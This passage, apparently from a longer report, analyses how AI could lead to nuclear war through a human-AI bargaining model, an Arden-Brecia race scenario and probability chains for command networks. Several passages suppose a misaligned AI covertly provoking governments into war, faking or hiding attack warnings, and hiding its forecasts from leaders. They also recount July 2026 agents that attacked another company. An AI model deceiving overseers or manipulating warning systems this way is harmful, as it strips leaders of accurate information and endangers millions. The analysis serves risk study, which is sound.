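A misaligned AI might be able to start a nuclear war but not want to. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein starts from the fact that most conflicts do not end in war, because war destroys things both sides want. He applies the bargaining model, a standard theory of why wars happen, to a conflict between people and AI systems with roughly human abilities and power.

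To illustrate the model, suppose people and an AI dispute 100 units of resources. The AI has a 40% chance of winning a war for all of them, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. On average, war would leave the AI with 30 units and people with 50. Any peaceful division that gives the AI between 30 and 50 units is better for both sides than war.

Now suppose the AI and the humans each think they have a 70% chance of winning. Each side then expects 60 units from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure. He also expects bargains to be fragile, because an AI that is growing more powerful cannot easily promise that it will still respect today's terms next year. The two sides may also find it hard to agree on limits to the fighting. An AI may have no cities, so the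 two sides could not agree to spare each other's, as governments can.

That last point weakens nuclear deterrence, which works by threatening what an opponent values. But an AI would have data centres, power stations and chip factories to lose, and it would need people to run them. Until it could manage without people, an AI that planned ahead would have a strong reason to avoid a large nuclear war.

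Secret provocation differs from the open conflict in Goldstein's model. If an AI tricked two governments into fighting each other, it would not have to win a war itself. The governments could not offer it a better deal, because they would not know it was involved. It might also expect to survive a small nuclear exchange far from the computers it ran on. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down anyway would have less to lose than one that expected to keep running.

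This is coherent in theory, but no known incident resembles it. It requires an AI that has a goal a nuclear war would advance, understands governments well enough to set them against each other, and hides its plan for as long as that takes. The agents of July 2026 had a much smaller aim, and in pursuing it they misunderstood the scorer, got in one another's way and attacked another company for no benefit.

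The agents' incompetence also undermines the argument that an AI would avoid nuclear war out of self-interest. That argument assumes the AI foresees the consequences of its actions and compares them with its goals. In July, hundreds of agents took serious risks because they were wrong about how a test worked. A warning system that reported a false attack because training had rewarded it for getting a reaction would not need to want a war or know what would follow.

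## A nuclear war between states over AI, with people in command

Governments could start a nuclear war over who controls AI, even if every AI system did what its operators wanted. Some analysts think that the first country to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, could dominate all the others. A government that believed this might attack a rival to stop it from getting AGI first.

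### How such a war could start

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries, Arden and Brecia, are competing over AI, and Arden is ahead. Brecia's spies report that AI systems now do most of the research at Arden's leading laboratory. Analysts disagree about what this means, but most tell Brecia's president that within a year Arden could have weapons no other country could resist. He believes them and demands that Arden stop training new models and admit inspectors. Arden's president could offer to negotiate, but her advisers think Brecia is bluffing, so she refuses.

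Brecia then tries a cyberattack, which delays Arden's work by a few weeks. Brecia's president could settle for the delay and try again later. Instead he orders conventional missile strikes on Arden's three largest data centres, at night, when few people are there, and announces that he has no other aims. Arden's president could answer by hitting Brecia's data centres, but she takes her generals' advice and bombs the bases that fired the missiles, where Brecia also keeps some of its nuclear missiles.

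Brecia's president now fears losing the rest of his nuclear weapons. He orders a single nuclear strike on one of Arden's naval bases, hoping to shock Arden into a ceasefire. Arden retaliates with a single nuclear strike.

People made every decision in this scenario, and each time they had another option. The scenario only requires the AI systems to be good at research. None of them deceived anyone or interacted with a launch system, so the war would be AI-linked but not AI-caused. A rule requiring humans to make launch decisions would not have prevented it, since both presidents had full authority throughout.

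### Why a strike could look better than waiting

Political scientists developed the bargaining model to explain wars between governments, and Goldstein applied it to people and AI. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* draws on James Fearon's version of the model and gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach a settlement that would leave both sides better off.

The first is private information. Each government knows more about its own strength than its rival does, and has a reason to exaggerate or conceal it. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show how capable a model is. A government with a new cyberweapon cannot prove that it works without giving the enemy a chance to repair the weakness it exploits. Brecia might therefore fear an advantage that Arden does not have, or ignore one that Arden has.

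Leaders may not know their own strength either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a government could enter a confrontation without realising that hackers had already compromised its forces. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon suggests that commanders who suspect hidden intrusions will have less confidence in any complicated operation, which could make them slower to start a war. Both could be right, because a government that doesn't suspect an intrusion lacks this reason for caution.

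The second reason is a commitment problem, which arises when one side is about to become much stronger and cannot convincingly promise not to take advantage of its new strength. Suppose Arden and Brecia share 100 units of wealth and influence equally. The winner of a war would take everything, but each side would lose 15 units by fighting. If each has a 50% chance of winning today, war would leave each with 35 units on average, while peace leaves each with 50, so neither has a reason to fight.

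Now suppose that a decisive AI lead for Arden would cut Brecia's chance of winning to 10%. Brecia could then expect to lose more from a war than it gained, so Arden could demand almost everything without fighting. If Brecia expects to end up with 5 units by waiting, it would do much better to fight now, which is worth 35. Both countries would still prefer a permanent agreement that gave Brecia 45 and Arden 55, since each could expect only 35 from war. But once Arden was ahead, nothing would make it honour the agreement.

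Brecia can't be sure that Arden's lead will be decisive. If it puts the chance at one in three, waiting is worth 35 units on average, the same as war. If it puts the chance any higher, striking looks better.

The risk of nuclear war raises that threshold. Suppose Brecia values a nuclear war at minus 100 units and thinks a strike has a 10% chance of causing one. The strike is then worth 21.5 units and beats waiting only if the chance of a decisive lead is above about 63%. If the chance of nuclear war is 30%, Brecia should wait even if it is certain to lose the race. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether leaders think they can keep a strike limited. Brecia's president thought he could, so he chose conventional missiles and announced modest aims.

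These figures also assume that destroying the data centres would stop Arden for good. A strike that only delayed Arden by a year would be worth much less to Brecia and would give Arden a reason for revenge.

If Arden already had AGI and Brecia was close to building its own, Arden might also be tempted to attack so that it remained the only country with AGI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios and finds war more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one, but judges the probability of war low in absolute terms.

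### Whether AI could expose submarines and mobile missiles

Brecia would have the most to fear if Arden's AI could find Brecia's nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as a second-strike capability. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive mainly by hiding, and AI might locate them by analysing far more sensor data than people can.

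*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a blog post, argues that AI-assisted research could go further and produce missiles accurate enough to destroy the launchers while killing few civilians, which would make a first strike easier to justify politically. The research might also produce defences against any weapons that survived. An attacker would need those defences even if each of its strikes was very likely to succeed. If Brecia had 100 submarines and launchers, and Arden had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, Arden would have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all.

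Fearon doubts that a leader could even estimate such odds. The attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it against a real enemy. A cyberattack would probably disable the enemy's command network only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The threatened country could add decoys, move its forces at random or keep missile submarines in a large inland lake, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. Against a perfect missile defence, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities.

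These countermeasures are plausible, though some are alarming. A bomb hidden in a foreign city would be much harder to guard than a missile in a silo. Fearon acknowledges that states may run new risks as they try to restore their ability to retaliate.

AI can also help forces hide. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that American forces use it for deception. An AI system that searches for mobile launchers is of limited use if another system controls hundreds of convincing decoys.

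Finding a submarine has not always led to an attack on it. Oliver Guest, in Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), notes that the United States was supposedly able to track Soviet submarines from their bases for much of the Cold War. No nuclear strike followed. He adds that missiles in silos do not depend on being hidden, although a country that relied on them more would have a stronger reason to launch on warning.

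The danger therefore comes less from a leader who plans a first strike than from a leader who thinks the other side is about to launch one. Fearon considers a premeditated attack unlikely and worries more that, in a crisis, each side will fear the other is about to strike first. Leaders can have that fear even if the technology doesn't work. In the story, Brecia's president used a nuclear weapon because he expected to lose his missiles, and he would have done the same even if Arden's AI had been unable to find any of them.

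Guest guessed that narrow AI, meaning AI built for particular tasks, would make nuclear war about 30% more likely over the next 30 years, and that weaker second-strike forces would account for about 45% of the increase. If the risk without AI were 10%, narrow AI would raise it to 13%, and weaker second-strike forces would account for about 1.4 of the three added percentage points. He calls these numbers subjective, and they assume that AI does not transform the world in the meantime.

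### Arms racing, miscalculation and shorter decision times

AI could also make war more likely without countries attacking each other's AI projects. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, it is very unlikely that any government would let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but AI could push people towards nuclear war in three ways.

The first is an unusually tense arms race. Countries have often felt able to compete while far behind their rivals. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, and today China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against America's 3,700. But according to the commentary, leaders seem to regard second place in AI as total defeat, and they fear that a country that falls behind will never catch up.

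*Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to think this fear is exaggerated. A decisive advantage might require a very large lead, and a country only slightly behind could still defend itself. It could also steal its rival's models. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level would stop the best-resourced state hackers. Theft could make war less likely, because Brecia would have less reason to bomb a model it could copy. Better security would protect Arden's lead but remove the least violent way for Brecia to catch up.

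The second route is miscalculation. Before the First World War, many leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured whoever attacked first. This belief helped hurry them into a war that favoured defenders. According to the commentary, there is a similar belief about AI today. Fearon guesses that AI will mostly help defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance. If he is right, the generals who expect a quick victory are making the same mistake as the leaders of 1914.

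AI can also mislead leaders. According to the commentary, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images as if they were real. And because countries hide their best military AI, nobody will know how two opposing systems interact until there is a real conflict.

The third route is shorter decision times. The commentary's main example is the hypersonic glide weapon, which uses AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors, so that defenders detect it later. According to the commentary, this could cut a window of 15 to 30 minutes to under ten. But O'Brien argued that these weapons take longer than ordinary missiles over long routes, and in Blair's timeline an American president already has only about seven minutes to think. The effect is therefore probably smaller than the commentary suggests for a large attack from Russia, and larger for targets closer to the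 launch site.

Its point about how people use time is more convincing. Leaders under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and then had time to drop them. Brecia's president would also have had time to reconsider if he had waited a week after the cyberattack.

All three pressures could turn a smaller war into one between nuclear powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) breaks this danger into the rate of smaller wars, the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that the fighting escalates, and the chance that diplomacy fails to stop it. The paper gives no numbers for these, but moderate increases can multiply into a large one. If AI raised the chance of involvement from 20% to 30%, of escalation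 from 10% to 15%, and of failed diplomacy from 5% to 10%, each smaller war would be 4.5 times as likely to become a great-power war.

Taiwan is the most obvious place for such a war. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that an AI race would increase the chance of a crisis there leading to war. A government could then be fighting over both AI hardware and an old territorial claim.

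### Whether the threat of sabotage could prevent a race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, proposed a way to deter states from racing for dominance through AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. A state that expected this would have little to gain from trying.

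In the bargaining model, MAIM would deal with the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power that causes it. Arden would not have to promise to use a decisive lead kindly, because it would never get one. But this works only if the threat is believable and both sides know what would trigger it.

An analyst at RAND disputes both in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also probably be too unreliable to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

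This objection is strong. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which it can confirm by waiting for the first explosion. MAIM would require a government to act on a prediction. Suppose that one suspicious AI project in 20 would give its owner a decisive lead, and that spies judge each project correctly 90% of the time. A government that acted on every alarm would then be attacking a harmless project about two thirds of the time.

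A threat of limited sabotage, such as a cyberattack on one laboratory, would be more believable because it carries less risk. Such sabotage would also achieve less, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the victim might not know who was responsible. That uncertainty makes sabotage safer for the attacker and harder to deter by threatening to retaliate.

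Mueller describes other ways to discourage an attack on AI projects. A country can harden or conceal its facilities so an attack would probably fail, or it can reassure its rivals by being more open or sharing technology. These approaches can conflict. If Arden moved its computers into secret bunkers, a strike would be less likely to succeed, but Brecia would know even less about what Arden was building.

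*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, whoever leads it. It calls for a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons. In the example, these measures would raise what Brecia expects to keep if it loses the race. If Brecia expected to keep 30 units instead of 5, it would still prefer a war worth 35 to certain defeat, but a 4% chance of nuclear war would be enough to make waiting the better choice.

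### Whether leaders would order a preventive strike

Past leaders mostly declined to start a nuclear war against a rival that was about to become more dangerous. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, but President Johnson let China test its first bomb in 1964. In both cases the United States faced much less retaliation than it would today. The United States and Israel did go to war in 2026 with Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The AI Frontiers commentary says that war may have been partly about nuclear weapons.

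An AI project also looks less threatening than a bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, and expects many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But it adds that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

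This makes it awkward for people who think AGI will be powerful to decide whether to warn leaders about it. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses a revised version of the RAND paper on preventive attack. He takes it to mean that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, so warning leaders about AGI could increase the danger. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* still favours telling them, because a peace that depends on leaders not understanding the situation could end as soon as they do. By 2026 it was too late to keep the idea from them anyway, as the American president was declaring that whoever wins AI wins.

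Most of these sources consider a deliberate attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme unlikely, and find escalation from a crisis easier to imagine. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* expresses the most concern. Its author is unsure whether nuclear war, misaligned AI or permanent totalitarian rule is the greatest danger from AI. The essay also argues that great uncertainty is alarming in itself. For example, if the risk of nuclear war is now 0.5% a year, and AI is equally likely to make it ten times higher or ten times lower, the average of the two outcomes is about 2.5% a year.

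That calculation depends on the number ten, which the essay uses as an illustration. The lower estimates also rest on judgement, since nobody has seen nuclear powers race for a technology like this. The few historical cases involve leaders who expected their own deterrents to survive.

### How AI could make an agreement easier

AI might help with the problems that lead to war in the bargaining model. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that an AI inspector trusted by both sides could examine a laboratory and report only the facts they had agreed to share. Arden could then show that it was not building a weapon without revealing how its models worked. An AI arbiter might also enforce a treaty. According to the essay, AI is also likely to help negotiators find settlements they would otherwise miss. Kempkey and colleagues think that AI tools for managing crises could limit escalation.

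According to the essay, the danger will probably grow before anyone trusts these tools enough to rely on them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain that inspection is difficult even in principle because civilian and military AI are often the same software on the same chips. Inspectors would therefore have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for instance by using distinct hardware.

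Slowing the race would give governments more time to work this out. But Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous part, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* favours a lasting slowdown but raises concerns that during a temporary pause some countries might keep working in secret, and that progress could be more explosive afterwards.

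Inspection would also have to produce reassuring findings to prevent a war. In the first version of the example, which leaves out the risk of nuclear war, Brecia strikes if it thinks Arden has more than a one-in-three chance of gaining a decisive lead. Findings that lowered Brecia's estimate from 50% to 10% would remove its reason to attack. But if inspectors confirmed that Arden was a year from dominance, Brecia would have a stronger reason to attack and would need some guarantee about what Arden could do with its lead.

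## How many failures a nuclear war caused by misaligned AI would need

In the imagined war between Arden and Brecia, every AI system did what its operators wanted. More has to go wrong for misaligned AI to cause a nuclear war, because all five conditions in the chain must hold: access, misalignment, an error that others miss, a launch order, and nobody stopping the weapons. Needing this many failures makes such a war less likely, and optimists conclude that it is very unlikely. But how much less likely depends on whether the failures are independent, and one misaligned system could cause several of them.

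### What each case tests

The 2022 tournament collected opinions about these conditions and tested none of them, so the table leaves it out.

| Case | Condition it tests | Did people keep control? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD alarms, 1979–80 | Others miss the error | Yes, within minutes | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | Others miss the error | Yes | The reported attack was implausibly small, and Petrov distrusted a new system |
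| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Others miss the error; someone orders a launch | No | Crews had little time or outside data, and the software was usually right |
| Perimeter | Someone orders or delegates a launch | Apparently | A Soviet marshal rejected the fully automatic trigger |
| Promises of human control, 2022–26 | Someone orders or delegates a launch | Untested | Most cover the decision but not the information behind it |
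| Simulated crises, 2024–26 | Misalignment; advice behind a launch order | Models made the decisions | The best-known game rewarded escalation |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Access; misalignment | Not for eight days | OpenAI had weakened its safeguards, and early signs did not reach the right people |
| RAND's scenarios, 2025 | Access; others miss the error | Hypothetical | RAND asked about extinction, a much higher bar than a nuclear exchange |
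| War between states over AI | Someone orders a launch | Hypothetical, but yes | Leaders feared that waiting would cost them more than fighting |

No case includes a misaligned AI system inside a nuclear command network, so nobody has seen the whole chain tested. No case shows people stopping an authorised nuclear launch either, and American procedures are designed to make that hard.

The strongest evidence is about whether people notice an error. If an AI system supplied both the warning and the second opinion, nuclear officers would have as little to check the system against as the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado.

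### Multiplying the conditions together

A worked example shows how much this could matter. Its figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis, and one uses AI to analyse satellite warnings. In one case, officers check the AI's analysis against radars and analysts that do not depend on it. In the other, the same AI also processes the radar data and drafts the president's briefing.

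| Condition | Independent checks | Same AI feeds the checks and the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has access to something that affects a launch | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| It is misaligned in a way that matters in this crisis | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Other sensors and people miss the error | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Someone orders a launch | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Nobody stops the weapons | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Chance of war in one crisis** | about 0.04% | about 1% |
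| **Chance of war in 20 crises** | about 0.8% | about 18% |

With independent checks, the chance of a launch order is low because a president who believes a warning can still wait for the first detonation. Without them, the chance rises to 0.4 because the AI that reported the attack also advises on whether waiting is safe.

War is 24 times as likely in the second version, even though both versions have the same number of conditions and the same probability of misalignment. Some people might think 0.05 is far too high or too low for that probability, but changing it would multiply both results by the same factor, so the ratio within a single crisis would still be 24.

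### When one cause produces several failures

Multiplying the probabilities like this is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions have already been met. The figure for human checks should therefore be how often officers would miss an error by this system, given that it is misaligned and may have prepared for those checks. Past false alarms mostly show how often officers miss errors in general, because causes such as a faulty chip involve no attempt to deceive them.

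Even a small chance that the checks share a cause of failure can account for most of the danger. Suppose an air force is 90% sure that its checks are independent. Its average risk per crisis is then about 0.13%, more than three times the risk if it were certain. Nearly three quarters of that 0.13% comes from the 10% chance that the checks are not independent.

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why people often fail to see such connections beforehand. He was interested in systems whose parts are "tightly coupled" and interact in ways that nobody fully understands. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part quickly affects the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow thought that serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems with both features, even if people ran them well. Extra safety devices do not always help, because each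 one is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1980, for example, NORAD had false alarms because a faulty component turned messages meant only to check that the lines were working into attack warnings.

Launch on warning is tightly coupled, since detection, discussion and a launch order all have to fit into about 20 minutes. The AI researcher Andrew Critch writes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that tight couplings often need more tight couplings to patch the problems they cause. For example, an air force might buy warning software because its officers are too slow, then buy a second AI system to check the first because the officers are too slow to do that as well. A war that began at that speed might be very hard to stop. Paul Scharre, whom Rodriguez quotes, thinks nobody has a good answer to how people could end a war that machines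 fight at superhuman speed.

Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with a more hopeful one in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the more hopeful theory, organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they have backups, train constantly and learn from their mistakes. Sagan went through the records of the American nuclear forces and found more support for Perrow's theory.

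One of his examples is a backup that could itself have caused a false warning. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the base was still there. In January 1968 the plane caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one, headquarters might have lost contact with both the radar and the plane and detected a nuclear blast at Thule, much as it would in a real attack.

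Sagan later described three ways adding backups can make a system less safe. A single cause may disable all the backups. People may take less care because they assume someone else is checking, and an organisation that feels well protected may take more risks. Reduced care can outweigh the benefit of a backup. Suppose one attentive officer misses 10% of errors. Two such officers working independently would together miss only 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 40%, together they will miss 16%, more than one attentive officer would miss alone.

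Perrow's and Sagan's work is evidence against multiplying failure probabilities as if every backup were independent, but neither showed that backups usually fail. None of Sagan's cases ended in an accidental nuclear war, and a comparison with other sensors exposed the 1979 attack warning as false.

### Other routes to the same war

The five conditions describe only one chain of events that could start a war. Oliver Guest of Rethink Priorities attributed nearly half of the added risk from narrow AI to weaker second-strike forces, 30% to delegating launch authority, 20% to leaders having worse information, and 5% to conventionally armed autonomous weapons.

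Most of these routes do not require misalignment, so they would add more to the chance of an AI-linked war than of an AI-caused one. But a misaligned system could also take some of them. Guest describes how a state or terrorist group might hack an early-warning system to show a false attack and start a war between two other countries. Leaders who knew this was possible might also stop trusting a warning system that showed no attack, because hackers could be hiding a real one. A misaligned system with the same access could fake or hide an attack without a human hacker.

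Catching the system might not end the danger either. If officers discovered an intruder in their warning network during a crisis, they would probably suspect the enemy before they suspected an AI company's runaway agent. They might then conclude that the enemy was trying to blind them before an attack, which would make war more likely.

Small risks from separate routes add up. If four routes each had a 0.8% chance of causing a war over 20 crises, the total chance would be about 3%. But some routes may contribute very little. Guest doubts that a clash between autonomous weapons could escalate to nuclear use within moments, because such weapons would often fight where communications are poor.

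### How the risk builds up over repeated crises

A 1% risk per crisis becomes 18% over 20 crises only if the risk in each crisis is independent of the others. That is a reasonable assumption about officers' mistakes, since different people will be on duty, but it is doubtful for misalignment, because a system that stays in service for all 20 crises either has the dangerous tendency or does not.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the system is misaligned from the start and stays that way. If the same AI feeds both the checks and the advice, the total then falls from 18% to about 5%, because in the other 95% of cases the system is not misaligned, however many crises occur. With independent checks, the total barely changes. With the shared AI, replacing the system before every crisis would bring the total back to 18% if each new model carried its own 5% risk.

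Dependence between failures therefore raises the danger within a single crisis but can lower it over many crises. People who criticise the optimists for assuming independence should also avoid assuming it when they add up the risk across crises.

### The dispute over estimates with many steps

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, not of a nuclear war. He divided the argument into six premises:

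1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that seek it but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage.
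5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith originally gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each given that the earlier ones were true. The product of these probabilities is about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Critics of the method object that splitting a claim into many steps can make the final estimate too low, because people are reluctant to call any single step almost certain. Carlsmith discusses this problem too. If a prediction depends on ten steps and each is really 98% likely, it has about an 82% chance of coming true. A cautious forecaster who puts each step at 90% will estimate about 35%.

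The number of steps also depends partly on how the argument is divided. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument with slightly different claims. It lists as a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith had included this condition in his description of the systems. He adds that his premises give only a lower bound on the risk, since AI systems could cause a catastrophe by seeking power even if some of the premises were false.

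The bias can also go in the opposite direction. One participant in the 2022 tournament thought that people fail to imagine each step properly, so their estimates for each drift towards 50%. This would push overall estimates like Carlsmith's towards 5% regardless of the true probability, since six steps at 60% each give about 5%. The same participant thought that perhaps an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's structure and put in their own numbers, so some of the tournament's forecasts may have the same bias.

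In the nuclear example, a forecaster whose figures drifted towards 50% would greatly overstate the danger. Moving every figure for independent checks halfway to 50% would raise the result from 0.04% to about 1.2%, a thirtyfold increase. Assuming that the same AI feeds the checks and the advice changes the result by less. The criticism of long chains therefore shows that modest errors at each step can greatly change the optimists' estimate, but not that the estimate is too low.

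Carlsmith argues that numbers are still more useful than a phrase like "significant risk" for finding out where people disagree. This seems right for nuclear war too. The multiplication is a poor forecast, but it shows that optimists and pessimists who agree about how often AI is misaligned could still have estimates that differ by a factor of 24 because they imagine different command networks.

### The optimists' best replies

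Optimists can accept all this and answer that armed forces do not have to build the dangerous version. A command network can use safeguards that work in different ways, as the United States does when it compares data from infrared satellites and radars. Such a network could even filter out one sensor's errors automatically by checking them against the others, so that officers would see a notice about broken equipment instead of a missile warning. Some nuclear forces also need very little technology when the decision is made. Guest mentions that British submarine captains carry letters telling them what to do after a nuclear strike.

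One good safeguard could remove most of the added risk. If the AI still writes the president's briefing, but independent radar data brings the officers' chance of missing the error back down from 0.6 to 0.1, the risk per crisis falls from about 1% to 0.16%. It is hard to know whether a safeguard is independent, though. Two AI systems from different companies may have learned from much the same text, and two agencies may buy the same model without telling each other.

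Optimists also point out that near misses lead to repairs, as the NORAD alarms did. If repairs after each crisis cut the remaining risk by a tenth, the total over 20 crises would fall from 18% to about 8%. A commenter on Critch's post extended this argument to AI, saying that governments were unlikely to deploy very powerful systems after a series of worsening incidents. He compared deploying them anyway to an alternative history in which the superpowers had used nuclear weapons in every war where they offered a temporary advantage.

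The same reader, following the researcher Anders Sandberg, argued that the large number of nuclear near misses is encouraging because it suggests that something strongly pushes events away from war. This argument has some merit, since if ten near misses had each had a 20% chance of ending in war, all ten would have ended peacefully only about 11% of the time. But historians may have counted incidents that were never close to war, and if one had led to an all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody left to count it.

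Repairs also depend on people recognising what went wrong. Technicians might blame a misaligned system's false report on a software bug, fix the bug and leave the misalignment in place. NORAD traced its alarms of June 1980 by running the system in the same configuration until the error came back, but a misaligned system might not repeat a false report while technicians were watching. An air force that replaces its AI every year would lose some of what it had learned about the old system's faults.

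Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, made another reply in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that an AI system capable enough for leaders to trust it with nuclear decisions should foresee the danger. He was responding to another commenter's scenario, in which leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that mostly try to serve them but are worse at the job than everyone believes. The systems commit to instant retaliation and honestly assure the leaders that this is safe. A conflict then begins and moves too fast for people to stop.

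Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He expected an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at predicting the consequences. A disaster should not surprise leaders, because the AI would have been giving them accurate odds of it.

The other commenter was less sure that leaders would judge the systems correctly. Leaders might see an AI outperform people at many other tasks and assume it was also better at avoiding war. Competition might rush them into using it before anyone had checked this. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies in the past. Even if leaders kept the power to overrule the AI, they might not do so once fighting had started, for fear that any pause would help the enemy.

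Shulman's argument is quite strong against incompetence, a form of malfunction, but much weaker against misalignment, because a misaligned system could predict the war accurately and conceal the prediction. Shulman's wider case in the same discussion assumed that AI advisers would be aligned well enough not to blatantly lie to their governments about a coming disaster. Leaders who doubted this could ask a second AI, but that would help only if the second AI did not share the first one's reasons to lie. The argument also mostly concerns full delegation, whereas in the worked example a president gives the order.

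### Measurements that would narrow the estimate

The whole chain is almost impossible to measure directly. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war in eighty years, and questions how much that war can reveal about the present. Researchers would learn more by measuring each condition separately, especially those with a wide plausible range. In the example, the probability of access is already 0.9, so raising it to 1 would increase the overall risk by only a ninth. The probability of misalignment might be 0.001 or 0.2, a difference that would change the overall risk by a factor of 200.

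The figure for access could still be wrong in the other direction. The AI Frontiers commentary quotes a study's conclusion that AI is unlikely to affect nuclear command and control much, because these systems have combined automation with human decisions for decades. A confidential inventory of every AI tool whose output reaches a nuclear commander would help settle this. It should include tools used in intelligence agencies and contractors' offices, where the study's conclusion may not hold.

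The most useful measurement may be how often two safeguards fail together. An air force could plant 1,000 false reports in exercises and record which ones fool its AI warning system and which fool the check on that system. Suppose each accepts 100 of them. If their errors were independent, about 10 reports would fool both. If 60 did, the check would be missing 60% of the warning system's errors, and the calculation should use 0.6 as the chance that the check fails once the warning system has. Testing each safeguard separately would show a 10% failure rate for both but not how often they fail together. The exercise would measure ordinary errors better than deception by a system that recognised the test.

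Researchers could estimate the chance of a launch order by having former officials play a president facing a false warning. An AI that endorsed the warning would brief some of them, and human staff who had seen the same data would brief the others. The difference in how often the two groups ordered a launch would show how much the AI's advice added to the chance, even if neither group behaved quite as a real president would.

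The Carnegie Endowment suggests that forecasting can help analysts find out why they disagree and help policymakers judge which safety measures work. Optimists and pessimists could both predict how many officers would reject a false briefing in these exercises. If their predictions were similar but they still disagreed about the chance of war, they would probably be disagreeing about how often AI systems are misaligned, and more exercises with officers would do little to resolve that.

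## Whether AI-linked disasters would become the main kind of catastrophe

The optimists' claim is about how many things would have to go wrong, while the pessimists expect AI to be involved in most major disasters, including nuclear war. Whether the pessimists are right depends partly on what counts as involvement. Their prediction could come true under a loose enough definition even if AI made the world safer, and it could fail under a strict one even if AI made nuclear war much more likely.

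### Three tests of whether AI caused a war

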